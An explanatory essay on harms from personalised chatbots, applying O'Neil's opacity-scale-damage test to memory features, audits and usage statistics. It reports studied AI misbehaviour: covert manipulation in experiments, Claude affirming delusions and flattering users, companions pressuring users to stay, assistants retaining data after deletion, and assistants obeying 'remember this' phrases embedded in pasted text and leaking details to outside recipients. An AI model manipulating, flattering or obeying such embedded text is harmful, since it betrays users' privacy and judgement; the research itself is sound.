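# Harms from personalised chatbots and AI assistants used at large scale

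## Opacity, scale and damage: a test made for scoring models

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions and converse in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, software trained on huge collections of text to reply to what a user types. People use them to draft letters, study, write code and get advice. Companion chatbots such as Replika serve mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT alone, up from 200 million a year earlier.

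Most of the big providers now tailor replies to the individual. Personalisation means changing a chatbot's output for one user, using information stored, supplied or inferred about that user. If someone tells Meta's assistant that they are vegan after it has suggested an omelette, the assistant can store that fact and apply it to later recipes. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, distinguishes personalisation from personality, which is a chatbot's human-like manner, such as friendly or sceptical. Personal data raises questions of privacy and consent, while a warm manner can lead people to depend on a chatbot even if the company holds no data about them.

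Research on unfair algorithms first focused on an older kind of system, the scoring model, which turns data about a person into a number or category, such as a credit score, that an institution uses to make decisions about them. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked for a hedge fund and then as a data scientist, proposed a test for harmful scoring models in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Its three criteria are opacity, scale and damage.

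A system is opaque when the people it affects cannot see what it does, what data it uses or what it is for. Scale is the system's reach, and O'Neil counted its capacity to grow as well as its present size. A system does damage when it works against the interests of the people it affects. The philosopher Owen King, in Loyola University Chicago's review of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, remarked that the damage in O'Neil's cases is usually accidental and takes many forms. He also observed that the definition, which identifies such models by their effects, does not explain why they arise.

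### A teacher's score in Washington

One of O'Neil's main examples of how the parts fit together is IMPACT, a rating system that the school district of Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to find its weakest teachers. For some teachers, half of the rating came from a value-added model, built by the research firm Mathematica, which estimated statistically how much a teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. The model compared each pupil's result in that year's standardised tests with the result predicted from earlier years' marks, with allowances for background, and the gap across the class became the teacher's score. The district added classroom observations and other measures, then dismissed the teachers with the lowest totals, the bottom 2 per cent after the first year and a further 206 people after the second.

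Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher with excellent reviews from her principal and from parents, was among the 206. Her low value-added score had outweighed the reviews.

The score was unreliable because a class holds only 25 or 30 children, and a child's marks can drop because of a move, a bully or trouble at home. Averaging removes only part of this noise. If luck affects each pupil independently, the random error in a class average shrinks with the square root of the number of pupils, so it is a fifth of the error for a single child with 25 pupils and would be a hundredth with 10,000.

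The other weakness was the starting point, the pupils' earlier test marks. Many of Wysocki's pupils came from a school where 29 per cent of children had tested as advanced readers, five times the district average, yet she found that many could barely read simple sentences. Newspapers later reported unusually many erasures on the earlier tests at 41 schools, a sign that adults may have corrected the answers. Teachers had a motive, since their jobs depended on the marks and good results could bring bonuses of up to $8,000. Inflated marks can make real progress look like decline. If a child's true level was 50, someone raised the recorded mark to 70, and the child reached 60 a year later, the next teacher's record would show a loss of ten points instead of a gain of ten. The district called the evidence suggestive but inconclusive, and the dismissal stood.

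What troubled O'Neil most was what came afterwards. An online shop that recommends lawn-care books to teenagers sees its clicks collapse and can correct the fault. A district that dismisses a teacher never sees how her next class would have done, so it cannot learn from her case that the score was wrong, and the departure of low scorers looks like proof that the system works. This is the feedback loop: the decision removes the evidence that could have exposed the error. (A school in a wealthy Virginia district hired Wysocki within days.)

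Mathematica is an interested party, but its rebuttal, *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*, corrects some points. The district later cut the weight of value-added scores from 50 to 35 per cent, and only about a fifth of its teachers received such scores. Five technical reports on the model were publicly available. Outside experts also observed lessons, and the firm argued that district leaders would have noticed if the scores had consistently conflicted with those observations.

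These points narrow O'Neil's charge but do not refute it. Public documentation helps a statistician, but a model can still be opaque to the teachers it scores. One Washington teacher pressed an official for months to explain the scores and learned only that a technical report was on its way. Comparing a model's scores with observers' ratings can show that the model is wrong overall but still miss an individual bad score. In Wysocki's case, evidence contradicting her score was already in her file.

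### From a score to a conversation

Very few of these methods can be applied to a chatbot unchanged, and the first difficulty is the output. If a bank approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 40 per cent from another, anyone with the figures can see the gap. Statisticians call equality of such rates statistical parity. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, points out that this measure applies only where there is a classification to count. A chatbot writes open-ended text, partly by chance, so the same request can bring different replies and an examiner has to compare distributions of them. A trivial change of wording can also alter the finding. The OpenAI team asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering, and the mix of educational and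 engineering answers varied with the user's name. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference between the names disappeared.

Someone who opens a chatbot wants help, whereas Wysocki did not ask for the score that an institution obtained to decide about her. Eloundou and colleagues distinguish first-person fairness, towards the chatbot's user, from third-person fairness, towards people whom a system ranks. They suggest that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. A chatbot user therefore usually has no refusal to appeal against. Any harm from a reply comes through what the user then believes, feels or does, so its cause is much harder to establish than when someone is dismissed.

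Chatbots are also harder to test because a relationship with one can build up over months, whereas a rating is issued once a year. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, includes the case of an isolated user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After the company updated the product, the replies turned cooler, and the user went through something like grief and stopped using it. This is one person's account and cannot show how common such attachments are, but it does show that a long relationship with a chatbot can cause harm even if no single message is objectionable. Researchers also cannot simply rerun such a conversation with one detail changed, because if the chatbot's first answer had been different, the user's later messages might have been different too.

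Finally, the value-added model applied one formula to every teacher who received a score. Any flaw found in the formula therefore applied to all of them, and the district could have listed the people affected. A personalised chatbot may answer the same question differently for two users because it draws on notes about each, and neither sees the other's reply. O'Neil's book already touched on this problem when it discussed tailored news feeds and political messages. As King's review notes, the complaint there was that people lost contact with competing arguments, not that one group fared worse than another. Discrimination law does not readily describe that kind of loss.

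The feedback loop also applies to chatbots, in a different form. Unlike the Washington schools, chatbot companies get plenty of feedback from the people they serve, who return or stay away. But this feedback mostly shows whether users liked the exchange. Berrick and Gray list longer sessions and higher sales among companies' reasons for personalising, alongside genuine demand from users. Someone whom a chatbot has misled in a pleasant way may well come back, and the usage figures don't distinguish that visit from any other. In 2016, O'Neil had a similar worry about firms that took rising revenue as evidence that their models were right.

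### Secrecy, unaccountability and the missing exit

In *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On* (2026), an interview of 28 July for the Super Data Science Podcast, the host asked O'Neil whether more powerful AI called for a sequel to her book. She restated her position that algorithms are terrifying when they are secret, when nobody in particular is responsible for checking them and answering for their mistakes, and when people have no choice about using them. Complexity, she said, had never been the reason. Her worst example was still the reoffending score, a prediction of rearrest that some judges consult when sentencing. It remains in use and is, in her words, "simple as pie", sometimes a questionnaire with the points added up. She added that chatbots that tell children to kill themselves would rank among the most terrifying algorithms of all.

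The restatement shifts the test's emphasis from scale and damage to accountability and exit, while secrecy is close to the old criterion of opacity. Chatbots fit the exit criterion badly because nobody has to download a companion app, whereas a defendant cannot decline a reoffending score. O'Neil did not explain how this third criterion applies to a product that people seek out.

Companies increasingly put a chatbot between customers and any human employee, as she complained elsewhere in the interview, which leaves those customers little choice about using it. It can also be harder to stop using a chatbot than to start. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, described messages in which the companion said it needed them, called the relationship irreplaceable or constantly asked for reassurance of their love. An adult can still delete the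 app, so these messages are pressure rather than compulsion, but that distinction means less for a lonely thirteen-year-old.

The benefits of chatbots make the test even harder to apply. In 2016 O'Neil acknowledged that scoring models help some people, who get cheap loans or shorter sentences, but argued that the number of others who suffer is what counts. That reasoning works best when the people helped are not the people harmed, whereas a chatbot can comfort someone in the evening and leave the same person a little more withdrawn from friends by the end of the year. Many users do benefit. A tutor that remembers which concepts a student has not grasped is more useful than one that starts afresh, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that specialist chatbots bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression. Its evidence on companions is mixed, with less loneliness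 in some studies and more among heavy users in others. O'Neil, who now supplies data analysis to lawyers for bereaved parents, doubts that chatbot friends help anxious children, but in July she presented this as a prediction she hoped to test once she had the data.

Almost any successful chatbot, harmful or not, is opaque to its users and operates at enormous scale. These two parts of the test therefore do little to distinguish between chatbots, and the case against a particular one depends almost entirely on the third part, damage.

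### Kinds of damage and how to measure them

Persuasion is changing someone's belief or choice, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's own judgement by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness. Researchers disagree about where fair persuasion ends. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. The process wrongs people by undermining their ability to reason, even if the attempt fails, while the outcome harms them only if they change their mind or behaviour to their own detriment. In the study's experiments, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so counting tactics cannot replace measuring their effect.

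Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that displaces other relationships or causes distress when the chatbot is withdrawn. Over-reliance is accepting a chatbot's output when one's own judgement or another source would have served better. The two can occur together. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an interview-based study of AI companions, participants came to treat a companion's advice as dependable, and one felt sad that they had no one but an AI to confide in. A chatbot discriminates among its users when it treats some of them worse in a way linked to a characteristic such as sex or race, for example by giving them less accurate answers. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a chatbot asked the same question suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John. A difference between two replies does not establish discrimination, because it could be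 due to chance.

To find out whether a chatbot causes any of these harms, researchers need a comparison. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which came first. A randomised experiment assigns treatments by chance, so in a large enough sample the groups start out alike, and a later difference suggests the treatment caused it. What the difference means depends on the control group. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues had people rate a belief from 0 to 100, then either chat with a model that had a covert goal or read information cards, and rate the belief again. The cards were also one-sided, so the studies compare the effect of conversation with that of slanted reading, not with the effect of receiving no information. To isolate the effect of personal data, an experiment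 has to compare the same chatbot with and without that data.

Results often come as an effect size. The usual one, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individuals vary:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) / SD

If scores on a loneliness scale have an SD of 10 points and chatbot users average 2 points higher than the control group, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If both groups' scores are bell-shaped and equally spread, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group 56 per cent of the time when d is 0.2 and 71 per cent when d is 0.8, compared with 50 per cent when there is no effect.

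An effect size measures how large an effect is, while statistical significance concerns how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults to rate the statement that they could not bear to lose access to AI chatbots. The median answer was 1 on a five-point scale in both the dependent and the non-dependent group, although the difference between the groups was highly significant.

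The conventional labels for effect sizes, such as small and large, deserve some caution. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls them arbitrary and notes that an intervention which reliably lowered suicide rates with a d of only 0.1 could matter a great deal. *Meaningful Associations Redux* likewise ties the meaning of small and large to the question and the context. An average can also hide rare but severe harm. If a chatbot makes one user in a thousand worse by three standard deviations and leaves the rest unaffected, the average shifts by only 0.003 SD. An experiment would need about 1.7 million people in each group to have the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift.

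## How a chatbot is tailored to one person, and what stays hidden

A language model by itself does not retain information from one conversation to the next. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that are the same for every user. To tailor a reply, the company's software has to give the model information about the user along with the new message. The text the model reads before it answers is called its context, and most personalisation consists of choosing what goes into it.

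### One message, step by step

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a user who writes that they will be in Singapore for work in July, with a few free days at the end, and asks for help planning the trip.

Before the user's message, the model reads the system prompt, which contains the provider's instructions and is normally hidden from users. It sets the assistant's tone and limits and lists the tools it can use, such as web search. The model may then read custom instructions, which are standing requests the user has written, such as to keep answers short.

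Chatbots also use stored memories. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, kept a list of short notes and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes notes without being asked. The version of June 2026 also updates notes over time, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. In OpenAI's example, the memory covers the user's interest in wildlife photography, a preference for quiet dinners and a need for strong air conditioning. Claude's memory has, since August 2026, consisted of short files on separate topics, which Claude updates during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

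The software can also search old conversations for relevant passages and copy them into the context. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (as of late October 2026), this happens only when past material is likely to improve the reply. The page also lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources. Google says Gemini can draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube if the user switches this on. A hotel confirmation in the user's inbox could then shape the Singapore plan even if they never mentioned it.

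A chatbot can also infer things about a user from the wording of a message. A work trip suggests a job and perhaps an expense account, spelling can hint at a country, and a name can shift the answer, as it did with "ECE". These inferences need no stored profile and may leave no entry that the user could later inspect.

The model then writes its reply from all of this material. Without memory, it sent OpenAI's example user to a crowded food hall on the first night and to the usual sights, but with memory it proposed a day at the wildlife parks, restaurants that take reservations and a hotel with reliable cooling. The second plan is plainly better for that user, which is the argument for personalisation. But the system doesn't always follow what users want. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests the new system followed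 users' preferences 71.3 per cent of the time, up from 55.3 per cent a year earlier.

Tailoring through context changes the replies one person gets, whereas training on users' ratings changes the model for everybody. When someone gives a reply a thumbs-up, the company can pool that rating with many others and use them to adjust the model's weights. Deleting a memory removes a note from one person's context but cannot undo training that has already happened. ChatGPT's personal accounts have a separate setting for training, and while it is on, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models. Someone can therefore switch memory off and still have their chats used for training. The difference also matters for tracing harm, because a habit of flattery learned in training reaches even people the company has stored nothing about, while a wrong note affects one user and may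 never show up in a general test of the model.

### What ChatGPT had stored about its users

European data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this right in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* to study the memories ChatGPT stores about its users. They analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data and donated it. ChatGPT had stored memories about 65 of them, with 2,050 entries in all, or about 32 each.

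Users had asked for very few of these entries. The researchers searched the messages before each entry for phrases such as "remember" or "note that" and found a request in 84 cases, or 4 per cent. ChatGPT had saved the other 96 per cent on its own. The search terms they give as examples are English, and 30 of the 65 people chatted mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. But the true share would have to be many times higher for users to have requested most of the entries.

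The researchers estimated that 28 per cent of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7 per cent contained data in the law's special categories, such as health or religion. About a third of the participants had health information in memory. According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive information unless a user asked it to. These percentages are rough, because a language model, GPT-4o, classified the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on a sample of 100. The 28 per cent figure may also be too low, because the GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and a lawyer could argue that every entry in a named account qualifies.

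The entries about people's minds were more revealing than the names and jobs. Just over half of all entries, 52 per cent, recorded a wish, plan, feeling, belief or similar mental state. Human annotators and GPT-4o agreed on this classification 93 per cent of the time. One entry noted a fear of failure in major career decisions. Another recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little immediate access to doctors and little money. Such a note could help an assistant give considerate advice, but it also describes the sort of weakness that manipulation exploits. Dash and colleagues studied only what ChatGPT stored, not how it used the notes.

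They also asked whether the entries were faithful to what users had said. Their main figure, that 84 per cent of memories are directly grounded in users' own context, measures word overlap, which is a weak test. If someone writes "my colleague is vegetarian" and the software stores "user is vegetarian", two of the three stored words match, but the note is wrong. The comparison text also included earlier memories, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that had triggered it, the overlap fell to 47 per cent.

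In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's history and judged whether the entry followed from it. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the ratings are too low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. Taken at face value, the ratings suggest that most entries were accurate but about 185 were doubtful, an average of nearly three for each person with memories. The study covers the older list of saved notes, and the summaries that have since replaced it for many users may be better or worse.

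### How a wrong guess turns into a fact

Many of the doubtful notes are trivial. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana, which is likely but not certain. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a similar mistake. Gemini may infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that someone loves golf, when they go there because of their son.

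*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up example of how such a note can spoil later advice. A user wants a restaurant for a colleague's farewell dinner and mentions that the colleague doesn't eat meat. The software stores a note that the user is strictly vegetarian. Three weeks later the user asks for a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant filters out beef and warns them about their diet.

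This user notices the mistake and can correct it. Suppose they had instead asked for somewhere nice to eat on their birthday. The assistant would have listed five restaurants with good vegetarian menus, perhaps without explaining the choice, and nothing would have looked odd. If the user books one, the software finds a booking at a vegetarian restaurant when it next goes through the chats, which seems to confirm the note. A month later, the user asks for a weekly meal plan and gets lentils and tofu, with advice on getting enough iron. By then several conversations appear to support a note that was based on someone else's dinner. This is a small version of the feedback loop in the Washington schools, because the assistant relies on the wrong note and so doesn't give the replies that would have exposed it.

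Mix-ups between two people seem to be uncommon. Zhang and colleagues worked with 1,079 memories that users had reviewed, 27.8 per cent of which users had marked as ones the assistant should not store. Only 15 cases involved confusion about whom a fact concerned, while 55 involved inferences that went too far and the researchers labelled 108 as false memory use. These are test cases, so the proportions in everyday use may differ.

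Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested how readily models invent facts about a user. They wrote profiles for 150 imaginary people and gave each of 12 models only three facts per person, such as an occupation and a hobby. Each model then carried out six tasks for each person, including choosing a birthday present for $100 and describing the person's home. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the 143,616 claims about the users into four classes: stated by the user, reasonably inferred in one step from what the user had said, based on a stereotype, or made up. The last two classes made up 35 to 49 per cent of each model's claims, with an average of 41.6 per cent. A human annotator who did not know Claude's answers agreed with it on whether a claim was unsupported in 95 per cent of 400 sampled cases.

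The two-fifths figure counts every unsupported claim, even one that happened to be true of the imaginary person, so it does not measure how much of what an assistant tells people about themselves is false. Some of the tasks practically required invention. The rate was 57.8 per cent when the model had to describe a stranger's flat from three facts, compared with 27.0 per cent for the gift, where it could build on a known hobby. The experiment also used models given a short prompt, not commercial products with months of memory. It does show that models commonly fill gaps about a person with plausible detail, and a system that saves its own output as memory can turn that detail into a record.

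Sun and colleagues followed this up in a pilot with two imaginary users and eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 started with about 18 inferred attributes in memory and ended with 125, though much of that growth came from instructions to keep earlier entries. More worryingly, the researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because the user later contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 continued to list an "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who described a first pleasure trip to a big city. Commercial systems may do better, since OpenAI designed its 2026 memory to update old notes, but updating a note when a trip ends is easier than detecting that a note was never true.

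### What users can see and delete

A wrong note does less harm if the person it describes can find and remove it. ChatGPT offers a memory summary and, below some replies, a list of sources that contributed to the personalisation. OpenAI states that the summary leaves out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it, and that the list may not show everything that shaped a reply. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, by contrast, states that users can see exactly what Claude remembers, topic by topic. Claude also displays its searches of old chats as they happen and links to the conversations it uses.

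*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit published in November 2026, compared such pages with what the assistants had actually retained. It gave each of two sock puppets, or simulated users with invented profiles, 83 attributes, from diet and income to passport number and self-harm. The values were unusual, so an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. In June and July 2026 the sock puppets mentioned these details while asking for everyday help on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and Replika. They never asked an assistant to remember anything.

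The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the stored memory, looked at the memory page, and asked the assistant about each attribute. In a separate test, they also deleted the memory, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Assistant | Attributes on the memory page | Attributes revealed at least once by direct questions | Direct answers revealing the attribute, memory kept | The same, after full deletion |
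|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | about 26% | 13.4% |

The third column is higher than the fourth because it counts an attribute if even one answer revealed it, while the fourth gives the share of revealing answers among all answers to direct questions.

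ChatGPT's page showed 33 of the 83 attributes, but questions revealed 59. Gemini and Copilot showed none on any page. Across the five assistants, the page showed a share of the attributes that was on average 21 percentage points lower than the share questions revealed. Claude's page and questions each revealed 21 attributes, but all the methods together revealed 26. Questions can also miss information. Copilot denied knowing a sock puppet's date of birth when the researchers asked for it directly, but disclosed it when they framed the request differently.

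The results on deletion vary more. After deletion, Gemini and Claude revealed almost nothing, while Copilot's rate hardly changed and ChatGPT's fell by only about a quarter. Some of the remaining disclosures may be due to delays in deletion rather than failures. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and when a user turns off the use of chat history, it allows itself up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has learned from past chats. Someone who deleted a painful fact might still find it there two days later. The Copilot figure also looks unstable, because its rate after deletion was 1.9 per cent in a second set of accounts. Two invented people are a small basis for ranking products, and the products were also changing. OpenAI was extending its new memory to free users around the time of the audit, and Anthropic redesigned Claude's memory shortly after it.

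To test another route into memory, that second set of sock puppets pasted in text, such as an email, that happened to contain phrases like "remember this", and then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 39.8 to 65.1 per cent, and Claude's from 31.3 to 47.0 per cent. An assistant can therefore treat words in a document as an instruction from its user. In a further trial, Jarin and colleagues used prompts intended to draw out personal details while Gemini was sending emails, and 59 of the 83 attributes reached an outside recipient at least once. The trial did not measure how often such leaks happen in normal use.

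Even when deletion works as designed, it can take several steps. In ChatGPT, the same fact may be stored in the memory summary, a saved memory, the original chat, a file and a connected email account, and deleting it from one does not remove it from the others. Choosing the option not to mention something again only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring it up. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may still use some context for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations. Anthropic says that deleting a conversation with Claude no longer removes the memories that came from it, so users have to delete those separately.

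Defaults probably matter more than any of these controls, since many people never open the settings. Memory is on by default in Claude's free and individual paid plans, and Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* announced the same default for Gemini's use of earlier chats when the feature reached all users in Canada. Gemini connects to Gmail or Photos only if the user chooses. Since August 2026, Claude has stored topics such as health, religion or politics only if the user opts in, and it shows a notice whenever it saves one. It never stores government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. These limits partly address the concern that Dash and colleagues raised about ChatGPT, but they depend on software recognising what is sensitive, and GPT-4o and the human annotators disagreed about that in a quarter of cases.

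People who want to keep a subject out of memory can use a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude, but they then have to repeat useful details, such as a gluten allergy, every time. A compromise is to reword messages so that they reveal less. Dash and colleagues trained models to turn a message such as "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 messages, nearly all the reworded versions revealed less about the person, and ChatGPT's answers stayed similar. But phrasing everything as a general question would not work for someone in distress who wants to be understood, not just informed.

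### What no settings page shows

The stored profile is only one of the things hidden from a chatbot's users. Even if every memory page showed the full profile, users would still not know how the model works inside, what instructions the provider has given it, what the company is trying to achieve, or how the chatbot would have answered someone else.

The model's internal workings are obscure even to the company that built it. An engineer can see that a note was in the context but cannot simply read from the weights why it changed a particular sentence. Google says Gemini can summarise how it personalised a reply, but a model's account of itself is weak evidence. When Sun and colleagues asked models to list what they could infer from the three facts and explain their reasoning, at most 4.6 per cent of the inferences were wrong. But the same models made unsupported claims about 42 per cent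 of the time while carrying out tasks. An assistant may therefore describe its knowledge of someone carefully and still rely on guesses when it gives advice.

The provider's instructions are simpler to disclose, because the company wrote them. Dash and colleagues used a leaked copy of a ChatGPT system prompt to establish what the assistant was supposed to store. There are arguments for keeping some instructions private, such as those that would help people get round safety rules, but these arguments hardly apply to a rule about which facts the assistant may store about its user. A user who does not know that rule can't tell whether the assistant has broken it.

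Commercial aims would remain hidden even then, since a system prompt need not mention what the company rewards its staff and models for achieving. In *Dreaming*, OpenAI names three aims for memory: to carry useful facts forward, to follow preferences and to keep up with the passage of time. These aims concern how well the assistant uses what it has stored, not whether the user wanted it stored or was better off for the advice. Jarin and colleagues point to an underlying conflict of interest, in that assistants are supposed to act for their users but the companies that build and run them have their own commercial interests. A memory page can show someone that ChatGPT has recorded their anxiety about money, but not whether the company gains, through advertising or longer use, when the assistant brings it up.

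The main thing users lack is a comparison between replies with and without personalisation. We know how memory changed the Singapore plan only because OpenAI published both versions, whereas an ordinary user sees one reply. Users could put the same question to an unpersonalised temporary chat, but they would have to repeat it many times to rule out chance. Zhang and colleagues have automated a similar comparison. Their program takes a proposed memory and generates three future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where it could mislead, for example because the request concerns another person. It then generates replies with and without the memory, and other models judge whether the memory improved them. These judgements matched users' own decisions on what to store in 75.2 per cent of cases. Storing everything would have matched 72.2 per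 cent, so the method is only slightly more accurate overall, although it is better at spotting memories that users did not want.

Comparing replies with and without the profile still doesn't show how the assistant treats other people. If it steered some users towards cheap loans and others towards expensive ones, each would see a recommendation that looked sensible, and only the company would have both replies. The company couldn't simply publish the conversations that would reveal the pattern, because they are private and belong to the people disclosure is meant to protect.

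## How rare failures become large numbers of people harmed

A fault that strikes one user in 10,000 would hardly show in a product with a few thousand customers. In a chatbot with a billion users, the same fault reaches as many people as live in a small city. A simple product gives the size of the problem:

people harmed = users × share exposed × chance of harm given exposure

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, as Rocha reported in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026). Users are exposed if they use the chatbot in a way, or get a kind of reply, that could do damage. If all 1.2 billion were exposed and one in 10,000 were harmed, that would be 120,000 people. The total grows with the number of users even if the rate of harm stays the same. In late February, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly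 users according to CTV News, the same rate would have meant 90,000 people harmed.

All three factors are uncertain, though not equally so. Altman's figure of 1.2 billion may count some people more than once. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers counted signed-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts could be counted twice. Nobody outside the company knows how many duplicates there are. Even if they made up a third of the total, the estimate of harm would fall by only a third.

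The share of users exposed depends on what counts as exposure. One measure is the use of chatbots for emotional support. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a survey in which 14 per cent of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support, and a British survey in which about a third of respondents had sought emotional support from them in the past year. Only about half of American adults use chatbots at all, so 14 per cent of adults is about 28 per cent of adult users. Multiplying 1.2 billion users by 14 per cent would therefore give half the right number.

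The chance of harm is by far the least certain of the three factors. JCOTS found little evidence for estimating how much harm chatbots cause across a whole population. If there are 0.8 to 1.2 billion users, 15 to 30 per cent of them are exposed, and each exposed person's chance of harm is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 (an invented range), then between 1,200 and 360,000 people are harmed. The high figure is 300 times the low one, but the ranges for users and exposure together account for only a threefold difference.

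### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Some of the best evidence on exposure comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors worked at the University of Toronto.

The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgements away from what they actually value, or leads them to act against their values. Anthropic gives the example of a person deciding whether to leave a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other work, or get them to put pay and titles above the creative work they care about. It might also draft a cover letter that hides their real motives, and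 they might send it unchanged. Losing a skill does not count by itself. For example, a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still knows where the ship is and chooses where to go.

A small Claude model first discarded conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

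| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | A severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

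How rare severe cases appear therefore depends on where the researchers set the threshold. For actions, the moderate level, at which a user regularly delegates significant decisions, is about 50 times as common as the severe one. The ratings are also imprecise. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The first filter also wrongly excluded about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

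The problem cases were most common in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, as did roughly 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. Beliefs went wrong mostly because Claude agreed with what users already thought, and much less often because it made something up. In some conversations it treated technical glitches and chance meetings as proof that someone was spying on the user. In others it wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Users generally asked for this help and accepted it, so Anthropic describes them as giving up their judgement voluntarily and says Claude complied when it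 should have redirected them.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, often with regret. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation favourably, presumably because they did not know it was false. In the same data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. Claude may have changed, different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

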